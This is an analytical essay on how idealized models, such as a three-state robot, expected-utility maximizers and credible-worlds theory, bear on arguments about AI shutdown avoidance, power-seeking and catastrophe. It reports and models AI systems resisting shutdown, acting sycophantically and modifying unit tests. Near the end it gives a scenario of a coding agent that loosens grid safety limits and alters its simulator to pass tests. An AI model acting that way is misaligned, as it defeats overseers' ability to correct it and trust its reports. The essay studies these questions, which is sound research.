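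The robot example allows a similar check. Suppose the owner penalizes resistance, so that staying on reduces the robot's payoff by c at every step after the first. Moving to Workshop and staying there is now worth 47 − 9c, and shutting down is still worth 2. The robot stays on if c is below 5 and shuts down if c is above 5. The original model is the case where c is zero.

Inter-model de-idealization compares different families of models. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. Physicists long suspected that the symmetry had produced the singularities, but they had no simple parameter to adjust to test this. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking used different mathematics, without the symmetry, and proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions. They defined a singularity differently,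 as a place where a path through spacetime ends, but Luo and Chua argue that the two concepts are continuous. The proof assumed that surfaces that trap light exist, and physicists could then examine that assumption. Demetrios Christodoulou later showed that such surfaces can form under general conditions.

The comparison can also be with a case from another field. Physicists can define the energy of gravitational waves precisely only in models where spacetime is flat infinitely far away. The philosopher Henrique Gomes and the physicist Carlo Rovelli argue that these waves carry energy, on the grounds that they resemble electromagnetic waves, which certainly do. Both kinds weaken with distance in the same way, and in both cases a detector at a large but finite distance gives nearly the idealized answer. Luo and Chua's verdict depends on whether the resemblance is physical as well as mathematical.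 That condition would be hard to meet for an analogy between the robot and a future AI system.

Measurement de-idealization compares a model with data over time to see whether the remaining errors shrink as scientists refine the model. Newton's theory at first predicted only about half of the observed rotation of the moon's orbit. Alexis Clairaut then carried the same calculation to a higher order of accuracy, and the discrepancy disappeared. Bohr's model of the atom predicted a constant of the hydrogen spectrum to three figures, and early refinements improved the model, but other errors persisted and physicists abandoned it.

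A single comparison can be weak evidence. One of Luo and Chua's cases is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that physicists also use to study fluids near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable. In the 1960s, the model gave 5.2 for one measured quantity, while older theories gave 3 and experiments suggested about 4.2. The Ising model was only slightly closer, and the case for it rests mainly on later improvement.

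Luo and Chua concede that a stricter reader may refuse to call the comparisons with other fields and with measurements "de-idealization", but they maintain that these are still ways of justifying a model. For advanced AI, the name matters less than whether researchers can carry out each check. They can vary a cost or build a different model today, but they can compare predictions with measurements only for systems that exist.

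### Harmless, removable or carrying the result

Modelers can test an idealized assumption by changing it and seeing what happens to the claim. The assumption is harmless if the claim barely changes. It is removable if the modeler can calculate how the claim changes and restate it with its limits. The claim depends on the assumption if it no longer holds after the change. This last case fits a principle from the philosopher John Earman, quoted by Luo and Chua, that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed.

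In the robot model, being off is permanent. This idealization is harmless, because the robot still avoids Off in all four of the original orders if the owner switches it back on at Desk after one step. The model also has no penalty for resisting shutdown. This idealization can be removed, because the claim that the robot avoids shutdown for most goals still holds with a penalty c, as long as c is below 5. However, the claim depends on counting Off as a single state.

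A model may need an idealization to support one claim but not another. Suppose the robot chooses optimally except that, at each step, it has a 3 percent chance of picking one of its three actions at random. It then has a 1 percent chance of shutting itself down at each step. The claim that it stays on forever is false, since its chance of still being on after 500 steps is below 1 percent. But it has about a 90 percent chance of being on after ten steps, compared with 1.7 percent for a robot that always chooses at random. The assumption of perfect choice is therefore necessary for the claim that the robot stays on forever, but can be dropped from the claim that pursuing a goal makes it stay on longer.

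A result should sometimes depend on a particular assumption. Here it depends on the robot caring about the future, as it should, because that concern is part of the cause being studied. It is a problem if the result depends on something absent from the verbal argument, such as the number of ways the robot can be off. If nobody knows how to change an assumption, it is safer to treat the result as depending on it and to state the assumption as a condition of the claim.

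## Treating AI agents as expected-utility maximizers

Like the robot model, many formal arguments about advanced AI treat the AI system as an expected-utility maximizer, which no existing machine is. This description combines several idealizations. Some isolate the cause that the informal argument is about, while others only make the mathematics tractable.

### What the model assumes

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, its choices can be described as maximizing expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley lists four:

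- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a preference between two options stays the same if both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

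In the shutdown argument, the cause is the agent's pursuit of a goal. Transitivity is part of that cause, because an agent whose preferences ran in circles would hardly be pursuing a goal. The other three axioms mostly serve the mathematics. Without completeness and continuity, a single number for each outcome may not capture the agent's preferences. Independence lets a modeler weight those numbers by probability, as in the risky doorway example.

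The model also assumes that the agent has one fixed utility function. This assumption too isolates a cause, since the argument is about an agent that keeps pursuing the same goal, but it leaves out an owner's possible attempts to retrain the agent.

Assuming that an agent has unlimited computation removes mistakes and the time and resources that thinking takes, much as Galileo's smooth plane removed friction. This separates the effect of the agent's goal from the effect of limited ability.

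The model separates the agent from its environment to keep the analysis tractable. The robot chooses, the world responds, and nothing in the world can change how the robot reasons. Real AI systems, though, run on computers that are part of the world they act on. But nobody thinks the sharp boundary makes an AI system resist shutdown.

Finally, the model assumes optimal behavior instead of learned behavior. This also makes the mathematics tractable, because the modeler can derive the agent's behavior from its rewards without describing its training. But leaving out training is a large omission, since it shapes how today's AI systems behave.

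### The argument from sure losses

Some researchers have argued that the maximizer model will become more accurate as AI systems become more capable. As Riley Harris summarizes it, the argument in Omohundro (2008) is that any other kind of agent could accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea further. His article on the website Arbital, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, begins by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is popular among academics. The argument from sure losses offers a reason that doesn't depend on popularity:

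1. An agent that violates the axioms can be led into a sure loss through choices that it finds acceptable.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will avoid sure losses.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will satisfy the axioms, and their choices will look like those of an expected-utility maximizer.

The conclusion is only about how the choices look from outside. The agent needn't have a utility function written anywhere inside it.

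The standard example is a money pump. Suppose an AI agent buys computing services for a company. It prefers provider A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay $10 to move to a provider it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers to move it to C for $10, and it accepts. It then pays the trader another $10 to move to B, and another $10 to move back to A. The agent has lost $30, and the trader can start again.

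The money pump works only if the agent considers each trade separately. An agent that foresaw the whole sequence of trades could refuse the first one, even though its preferences were still circular.

In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, an agent that violates the axioms behaves worse than it could have, even if no trader comes along to exploit it. Strong enough optimization should already have removed any violation simple enough for humans to predict, so we should not expect to predict any particular inconsistency in a very capable agent.

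### Whether capable agents must be coherent

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales disputes every stage of the argument. He rejects three claims, which Harris lists: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict how agents that maximize it will behave.

The buying agent shows why someone might doubt each of these claims. Finding every inconsistency takes effort. With 100 providers, there are 161,700 sets of three that could contain a cycle, and an agent that rarely meets a clever trader might lose less by not checking them. It could also protect itself with a crude rule, such as never paying to return to a provider it has left, which would stop the money pump without making its preferences consistent. Even if we knew the agent was a maximizer, we would still need to know what it valued.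 *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* adds that in many situations no useful notion of power ranks the agent's options, so a general tendency to seek power would not help us predict its choice.

A defender can reply that agents will still become coherent, only more slowly. If an inconsistency leads to worse outcomes, the agent or its developers have a reason to remove it, and more capable agents will be better at finding it. This is a reason to expect a tendency toward coherence, but it doesn't show that advanced AI will satisfy all four axioms. Bales thinks the way the argument fails can teach us how to model advanced AI.

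In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (writing as EJT) argues that no theorem shows that an agent must be representable as an expected-utility maximizer or else be liable to choose strategies that are worse than another available strategy. Many people had written that such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, starts from axioms about preferences and doesn't mention such strategies.

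Completeness is the main difficulty. An agent can lack a preference between A and B without being indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, adding a $10 credit to A would make it prefer A. If its preferences are incomplete, it may still prefer neither, just as $10 would not settle a hard choice between two careers.

An agent with such a gap might swap A plus the credit for B, and then swap B for plain A. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost $10. It can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A with the credit, it refuses plain A and keeps B. It can follow this rule and still have incomplete preferences.

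Violating continuity does not necessarily expose an agent to a sure loss either. A medical AI might rank any reduction in a patient's risk of death above any amount of money, and use money only to break ties. Its preferences violate continuity because no amount of money would make up for even a tiny extra risk, but they contain no cycle that a trader could exploit.

Some critics of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is obviously a coherence theorem, but that is mostly a dispute about what to call it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version made the stronger objection that Thornley needs a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of constructing exploitative trades. A defender of the argument from sure losses could also point out that, under the rule, an agent that has refused plain A behaves as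 if it preferred B to plain A, so an observer may see fewer gaps in its preferences as its history grows. But that argument was supposed to show that capable agents need complete preferences, and the rule shows that they can avoid this kind of loss without them.

### Whether coherence means having a goal

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem, which is that knowing an agent maximizes expected utility might tell us nothing about what it will do. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument: any behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so an agent can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed.

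Coherence is consistent with any behavior, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out. The agent that paid $30 to end up where it began is a perfect maximizer if we assign a utility of 1 to the exact history in which it does this and 0 to every other history. We can construct a utility function the same way for a robot that resists shutdown and for a robot that shuts down immediately.

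The three-state model avoids this problem because it attaches rewards to states instead of whole histories, which rules out some behavior. For example, walking back and forth between Desk and Workshop forever is optimal only if the two rooms are equally good. But attaching rewards to states is an extra assumption about what the agent values, which the argument from sure losses does not establish.

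Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect pressure toward goal-directedness, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. This conclusion is more plausible than the claim that every advanced AI will be a maximizer, but it still assumes that the agent has preferences about outcomes. Making an agent more coherent won't give it a long-range goal if what it values is, for example, following a particular procedure.

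A utility function is informative when it is much simpler than the behavior it describes and predicts choices beyond those used to construct it. Researchers can test this on actual systems.

### Solving the unbounded problem first

One can also defend the maximizer model without predicting that AI systems will resemble it. Nate Soares does so in *MIRI's Approach*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He proposes choosing research problems by asking what we still could not solve if the challenge were far simpler.

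His example is a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. The computing power is effectively unlimited and the goal is simple, yet Soares said that nobody knew how to write the program. Researchers did know how to solve many other problems by brute force. To get the highest score from an indestructible box that gives out scores, for example, a program can consider every hypothesis about the box up to some level of complexity, discard those that don't fit its observations, and choose the actions with the highest predicted score. That program doesn't have to understand what is in the box, whereas the diamond program has to find the carbon atoms in its own predictions, and keep doing so if it later discovers that atoms are made of smaller particles.

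Soares compared this to the history of chess programs. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a supposed chess-playing machine must be a hoax because no machine could play chess. It was a hoax, but in 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching through all possible continuations. No real computer could complete that search, so Deep Blue, which beat the world champion more than four decades later, relied on shortcuts. Soares argued that someone who didn't yet understand the ideal search was not ready to design the shortcuts.

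Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* makes a similar case with an imaginary world where people have built rockets by trial and error but haven't discovered calculus or Newton's laws. They can't plan a trip to the moon, even in a simplified setting without wind or bad weather. This illustrates what Yudkowsky thinks is missing from AI research, but it doesn't show that AI researchers are in the same position as the imagined rocket builders. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that theory alone wasn't enough for real rockets, because engineers had many other problems to solve, many of them at least as difficult.

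The method assumes that the unbounded problem is easier than the real one, but unlimited computation sometimes makes a problem harder. In Soares's example, if the box can be broken, a program that searches every plan will probably find one that opens it and sets the score to the maximum. A weaker program might never find that plan. *Unbounded analysis*, which defends the approach, accepts that unrealistic setups have standard pitfalls, such as presenting an ideal solution as nearly complete when the practical part is most of the work.

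For the shutdown argument, this defense therefore gives a reason to study maximizers, but not to expect real AI systems to behave like them. An engineer might use the three-state robot to work out what would make an optimal agent accept shutdown, and the answer could be useful even if no real system ever chooses optimally.

### Removing the assumptions

A simple way to limit the robot's computation is to stop it from looking ahead. Suppose that in the larger building from earlier, where eight more rooms lie beyond Workshop, the robot compares only the rewards of the states it can enter next. From Desk, these are Desk, Workshop and Off. The robot enters Off when Off has the highest reward of the three, which happens in a third of all reward orderings, compared with one eleventh for the optimal robot. It goes to Workshop in another third, compared with nine elevenths. It still avoids shutdown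 in most orderings, but it no longer tends to seek access to more rooms, because it doesn't consider their rewards.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider a range of decision procedures, from optimal to random. They show that power-seeking tendencies don't require optimality, as long as changing a procedure's settings can redirect its choices in the right way.

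Researchers have made less progress on the boundary between agent and environment. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it can't hold a complete model of that world, and its own workings can change. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* includes realistic world-models and logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, in its research agenda. Solving these problems would be a step toward a more realistic model. The breakable box suggests that the conclusions most at risk are those that assume an agent will keep doing the task its designers had in mind. An agent that can change its own score directly may stop doing that task, although it may still have a reason to stay on if that keeps the score high.

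Dropping completeness changes the shutdown result. Suppose the robot prefers Workshop to Desk but has no preference between being off and being in either room. If it stays on, it still has a reason to move to Workshop, but it no longer has a reason to avoid Off, and a small bonus or penalty need not give it one. To use this as a safety measure, someone would still need to find a way to train this lack of preference into a real AI system and keep it there.

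In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramár study trained agents instead of optimal ones. An agent can learn any of several goals that fit its training equally well, and these goals may lead to different choices in new situations. Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent learns one of these goals and then, in a situation that did not come up in training, has to choose between shutting down and staying on.

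Suppose the robot was trained only at Desk and in Workshop, and now has to choose between Off and a new room, Lounge. Training fixed the rewards for Desk and Workshop but not for Off or Lounge. In this model, the robot collects the reward for Off only once but can collect the reward for Lounge repeatedly. If Off gives 40 and Lounge gives 3 per step, then with γ at 0.9, Lounge is worth 30 in total and the robot shuts down. If the two numbers are swapped, Lounge is worth 400 and Off is worth 3, so the robot stays on, even though both sets of rewards fit the training equally well.

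Swapping the two values doesn't always turn a goal that favors staying on into one that favors shutting down. If Off is worth 8 and Lounge is worth 3 per step, the robot stays on both before and after the swap, because Lounge is already worth 30 in total. More of the possible goals therefore favor staying on. Krakovna and Kramár use this kind of swap to prove that, under their assumptions, trained agents are still likely to have an incentive to avoid shutdown.

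The conclusion therefore does not require the agent to optimize exactly the reward its designers chose. But the proof does assume that the agent has learned a goal and pursues it in new situations, and that the possible goals are weighted in a way that makes the swap informative. The advantage of staying on also depends on shutdown being rewarded only once. In the original three-state model, the robot kept collecting the reward for Off, so staying on did not have this advantage.

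### Measuring the preferences of language models

Language models, the systems behind current AI chatbots and agents, are not built as expected-utility maximizers, but researchers can test how closely the models' choices fit that description. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models to choose between two outcomes at a time. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The pairs came from a set of 500 possible outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty. The researchers asked most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

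They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages one unit apart and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the one with the higher average about 84 percent of the time.

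The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 percent expected if they had chosen at random between each pair. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting, and did so more accurately for larger models. This answers part of Shah's objection, since a utility function made up to fit one history would not predict new choices.

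The same study contains evidence against one part of the maximizer model. The robot discounts rewards by the same factor at every step, but a hyperbolic curve better fitted GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later, and this was increasingly true of more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the models give considerable weight to the future. Hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent reverse its plans. Suppose an agent values a delayed payment by dividing it by 1 + 0.5t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,400 in a month, because the later payment is worth about $933 to it. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $143 and $187, so it plans to wait for the $1,400, but once the year has passed it will prefer the $1,000.

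#### Are the preferences consistent?

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) also found that more capable models have fewer cycles, this time in a more demanding setting. It tested 20 models from 10 providers and required them to start or complete the tasks they chose, such as answering a question or doing a piece of professional work. However, the paper cites a concurrent study by Yamin and others that found only moderate coherence.

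Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test and got a less favorable result. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A consistent model should never choose a statement less often when it is made more desirable. On average, only 59.5 percent of the seven-version sequences met this condition. Scores ranged from 10.1 percent, for a model that had not been trained to act as an assistant, to 80.1 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on.

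When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the one intended to be better about 97 percent of the time. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. With reasoning off, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models scored 25.3 percent, the middle one 54.1 and the largest 41.3. Turning reasoning on improved all three scores.

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the sequence counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 8 percent chance of a dip, only about 61 percent of sequences would pass. The result is compatible with a strong overall trend, and Ajayi and colleagues did find that a statement's position in its sequence helped predict choices they had held back. Their evidence counts against the models having exactly consistent preferences, but much less against their having roughly consistent ones.

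#### Are they complete, and is there only one ordering?

Forced choice makes a model's preferences look complete, because the model has to pick an option. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that when some models had no clear favorite, they always answered "A" or always answered "B", regardless of the order of the options. They interpreted this as indifference and averaged the answers over both orders, which improved the fit of the utility function.

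*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports part of this interpretation, because position mattered most when the options were close in utility. Position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one option was better in every respect, 14 percent of those that involved a trade-off, and 42 percent of those in which the options had equal utility by the study's measure. But these results don't distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. To do that, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then chose it consistently.

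*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models say that two options were equal or that the answer depended on the circumstances. When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers 48.2 to 100 percent of the time. Some of those answers may reflect caution learned in training, but the result makes it hard to treat forced choices as evidence for completeness.

The assumption of a single utility function is also in doubt. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested open-weight models, whose parameters are publicly available, on questions ranging from populations to which joke is funnier. Several underlying rankings predicted the models' choices better than one did.

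#### Do the preferences guide behavior?

The shutdown argument depends most on whether a system acts on its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This shows that the preferences carry over between kinds of question, but naming a painting takes no effort and has no consequences.

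*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4 percent of held-back choices. Zhou and Ackerman then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation was judged the best. For each task, they compared work done for an outcome the model ranked highly with work done for one it ranked low. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the work for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

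The models could have done better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to try hard. The models may not have believed the sponsor's offer, but the cause it would fund did affect their work, which got worse when the money was going to a harmful one. An expected-utility maximizer with the fitted utilities would have worked harder for the outcomes it ranked highly, if it believed the offer and could improve its chances by doing so.

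## Models as credible worlds

Present-day AI systems only roughly fit the description of an expected-utility maximizer, but a loose fit is normal for toy models. People still draw conclusions about the world from such models, sometimes with good reason. Sugden tried to explain how, using Akerlof's model of the used-car market and Schelling's grid model of segregation. He thinks a good toy model describes an imaginary world that could have been real, and that we generalize from it to the actual world much as we generalize from one real city to another.

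### A market where nothing sells

Buyers in Akerlof's model know only the average quality of the cars on sale. A car's quality is the amount of money it is worth to its owner, and the same car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer.

Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and each is worth 3/2 as much to buyers. At a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $6,000 offer them for sale. Those cars are worth $3,000 on average to their owners and $4,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay $6,000. If the price drops to $4,500, the owners of the best of these cars withdraw them, and the rest are worth only $3,375 on average to buyers. At any price p, the cars on offer are worth p/2 on average to their owners and 3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4 to buyers, which is less than p, so nothing sells.

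Akerlof then changed one assumption, with owners now knowing as little as buyers. Everyone values each car at the average for all the cars, which is $5,000 to an owner and $7,500 to a buyer, and cars sell at a price in between. So in this model, the difference in information stops the trade.

The market collapses completely only because the worst cars are worth nothing. If qualities range from $2,000 to $10,000, then at a price of $6,000 the cars offered for sale are worth an average of $4,000 to their owners and $6,000 to buyers. The worse half of the cars can therefore sell, but the better half stay with their owners, so bad cars still drive good ones out of the market.

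### A city made of coins

On Schelling's grid, a coin's neighbors are the coins on the eight squares around it. Under the one-third rule, a penny with eight neighbors stays put only if at least three of them are pennies. Suppose it has exactly three and one of them moves away. Now only two of its seven remaining neighbors, or 29 percent, are pennies, so it moves too, and its departure may cause others to move. Chains of moves like this help explain how a mild preference can produce sharp separation. Sugden adds that the coins separate at any level of tolerance short of complete indifference.

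Strictly speaking, these results hold only in worlds with the features that Akerlof and Schelling gave them. But Schelling wanted his readers to accept something more general about real cities. If he had claimed only that people who lived on a checkerboard, came in two colors and followed his rule would separate, he would have stated a theorem and made no claim about Chicago.

Schelling constructed the checkerboard himself, rather than removing complications from a real city in the way that Galileo reduced the friction on a real plane. So there is no good answer when Sugden asks what we would have to seal off to make Norwich resemble a checkerboard.

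### Three patterns of inference

Sugden's three patterns of inference, explanation, prediction and abduction, all start from a model in which some factor F causes some regularity R. In explanation, the added premise is that both F and R occur in the real world. In prediction, it is only that F occurs. In abduction, it is only that R occurs, and the conclusion is that F occurs too. For example, a visitor to a segregated town might infer that its residents prefer not to be heavily outnumbered.

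All three patterns require an inductive step from particular cases to a wider class, because F has to cause R outside the model as well.

Sugden considers two ways to justify that step before he offers his own. The first is to assume that causes add up, as Mill thought they did in society, so that F makes the same contribution everywhere. Sugden finds this implausible as a general truth about economic life. The second is to vary the details of a model and see whether the result persists. That helps, but it supports inferences only from some models to other models.

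Sugden's own proposal starts from ordinary induction. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia, Detroit and Pittsburgh will expect to see it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. Sugden thinks an imaginary city can support the same kind of inference if we can see it as a city that could exist, given what we know about how the world works. He compares credible models to realistic novels, whose characters are invented but must act as such people would.

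Schelling's city is less like Baltimore than the comparison suggests, because it contains only the cause of segregation that he put into it. Baltimore contains every cause that operates there, including any that nobody has thought of, so we can use it to judge what to expect in Cleveland even if we can't explain segregation in either city. Schelling's city is a good guide to Cleveland only if the cause he chose is important there.

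### What makes a model credible

Sugden's criteria come from his own work as a modeler, and he says they are far from a complete answer. One is that the assumptions should fit together naturally. An economic model can be useful whether it assumes well-informed, highly rational agents or poorly informed agents who follow rules of thumb. But if agents are hyper-rational in one context and follow rules of thumb in another, for no apparent reason, the model has the same fault as a novel in which someone acts out of character. Readers will suspect that the modeler chose the assumptions to get a particular result.

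The assumptions should also fit what we know about real causes. Akerlof assumed that prices move to the level at which supply equals demand, and there is evidence for this from natural and laboratory markets. Psychological and sociological evidence supports the mild preferences in Schelling's model.

A model's details don't have to match any actual case. Nobody thinks buyers value cars at exactly 50 percent more than their owners do, but the figure is representative enough. Similarly, a novelist who needs a middle-aged Englishman can invent a 48-year-old from Ipswich called Frank, but shouldn't call him Duck Bill Platypus, Sugden's example of an unsuitable name.

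### Is credibility enough?

Alexandrova and Northcott, in *Progress in Economics*, object that we judge a model's credibility by our background knowledge, so these judgments cannot take us beyond it. Their example is again auction design. When US officials planned the 1994 auctions of radio licenses, nobody's background knowledge could have shown which design would work best. Alexandrova and Northcott accept that credibility can help us decide which hypotheses to consider, but deny that it can show that a model explains something or justifies a policy.

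The objection doesn't account for how much people can learn by working out what their beliefs imply, as the teacher did with her pupils' birthdays. A credible model can also suggest something nobody has observed. In *Credible Worlds, Capacities and Mechanisms* (2009), Sugden restates his account and discusses game-theoretic models of animal contests that allow for stable but paradoxical customs, such as the owner of a territory always giving way to an intruder. The biologist John Maynard Smith later learned of a few apparent cases in nature. But it took observation to show that such customs existed and were rare, so the models' credibility played a role close to the limited one that Alexandrova and Northcott allow it.

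Cartwright (2009), in *If No Capacities then No Credible Worlds. But Can Models Reveal Capacities?*, doubts the inductive step from a model to the real world. She argues that we should not extend a conclusion to cases that we know differ in relevant ways. Since the results of economic models depend on unrealistic structural details, she considers applying them to a real situation "a bad bet". She accepts that a model can describe a parallel world, but argues that it generally still serves to isolate a cause.

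In 2009, Sugden replied to Cartwright's doubts about Schelling's model. Cartwright had cited a variant by Pancs and Vriend in which people always prefer more integration and don't mind whether they are in the majority or the minority. The outcome then depends on the shape of the space they live in. Sugden answered that this preference is completely different from the one Schelling assumed, and that people with Schelling's preference separate in spaces of various shapes.

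This is a good defense of Schelling, because it shows that his result doesn't depend on the layout of the board. It doesn't help a modeler whose result does depend on an unrealistic structure. Sugden had also become more cautious by then. He regretted calling Akerlof's and Schelling's strategies clearly realist, and acknowledged that many modelers see their work as conceptual exploration.

Hoyningen-Huene (2018), in *Sugden on Economic Models*, argues that the step is abduction and that Sugden mistook it for a form of induction. Induction requires cases that belong to the same natural kind, and he thinks model cities and real cities differ too much in their causes to form one. The abductive argument is that a real city is segregated, and cities whose residents have mild preferences become segregated, so this city may be one of them. But cities where public policy keeps groups apart become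 segregated too, so the model provides only a potential explanation. To establish that it is the actual explanation, researchers have to rule out the alternatives, for example by showing that the city never had such a policy.

Credibility still matters on this view, because it helps researchers decide which rival explanations to exclude. But Hoyningen-Huene's kind of abduction begins with an observed effect. Researchers can therefore use it to explain how current AI systems behave, but not to predict how systems that nobody has built will behave.

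### From sycophancy to a modeled cause

Researchers have already observed sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Epistemic Traps* that it comes from a mistaken belief about what people approve of. In their model, an agent either agrees with a user's stated belief or honestly corrects it, then learns whether the user approved. The agent assumes that the approval rates for agreement and honesty always add up to 100 percent, so it cannot represent users who usually like both.

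Suppose users approve of agreement 60 percent of the time and of honesty 80 percent. An agent that always agrees sees 60 percent approval, infers that honesty would get only 40 percent, and keeps agreeing, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct its mistake. An agent that starts out honest sees 80 percent approval and stays honest. Xu and colleagues prove that agents of this kind are certain to end up honest only if honesty gets approval more than half the time and agreement less than half.

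The abduction goes from observed sycophancy to this mistaken belief, but the same paper contains a rival explanation. An agent with perfectly accurate beliefs will also be sycophantic if agreement gets more approval than honesty, and Xu and colleagues say that human preference data often does favor agreement. If the approval rates are 70 percent for agreement and 40 percent for honesty, both kinds of agent will agree with the user, so observing agreement favors neither explanation. If the rates are 60 percent for agreement and 80 percent for honesty, only the agent with the mistaken belief could settle on agreement.

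Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models matched their predictions, and that a theory of agents with accurate beliefs could not account for the results. Experiments that separate the two explanations are much better evidence than sycophancy alone, but they don't show whether the mistaken belief also causes the sycophancy people encounter in everyday use.

### Catastrophe from a fixed objective

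Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a model for prediction in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI system pursuing a fixed objective will tend to cause a catastrophe, because designers cannot put enough information about what they want into the objective.

In the model, the designer's true reward function, r\*, gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. It is too complex to write down, so the agent receives a proxy reward function, r̂. Both functions are "consequentialist", meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent achieves it. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

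Marklund and colleagues measure how much information the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward r\* by the mutual information between the two, I(r\*; r̂), in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the agent constructs the proxy from a message of k bits, the mutual information cannot exceed k. So if a safe proxy needs high mutual information with the true reward, the designer has to supply at least that many bits of data.

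The model defines a catastrophe relative to two baselines. The first is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless. The second is the expected true reward when a very capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be close to zero and much worse than the first, since the agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. They set a safety threshold between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic, whether or not it involves human extinction.

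The main theorem has two important conditions:

- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another.
- The true reward function is independent of what the agent is able to bring about.

If the agent nevertheless performs at or above the safety threshold T, then:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/a) × D, where D = T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))

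Here b is the unrelated-goal baseline plus half the standard deviation of the reward it yields. The attainability of the most attainable outcome, a, is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent trying to produce that outcome would succeed. If T is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With that value of D, if a is one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 4 million bits.

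The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, and identifying one good outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it. The proxy therefore has to identify enough good outcomes to include one the agent can reach. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the agent will have to go through about a million on average to find one it can reach, and the designer has to supply information about all of them.

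Four million bits is only half a megabyte, but Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a real coding agent, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

### Which assumptions are credible?

Parts of this model fit current practice well. Developers train AI systems on proxies, such as reward models fitted to people's choices between answers. Marklund and colleagues also cite recent reports of agents modifying unit tests to improve their benchmark scores.

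They also tell a story that meets Sugden's criteria. A coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and alters the simulator so the code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

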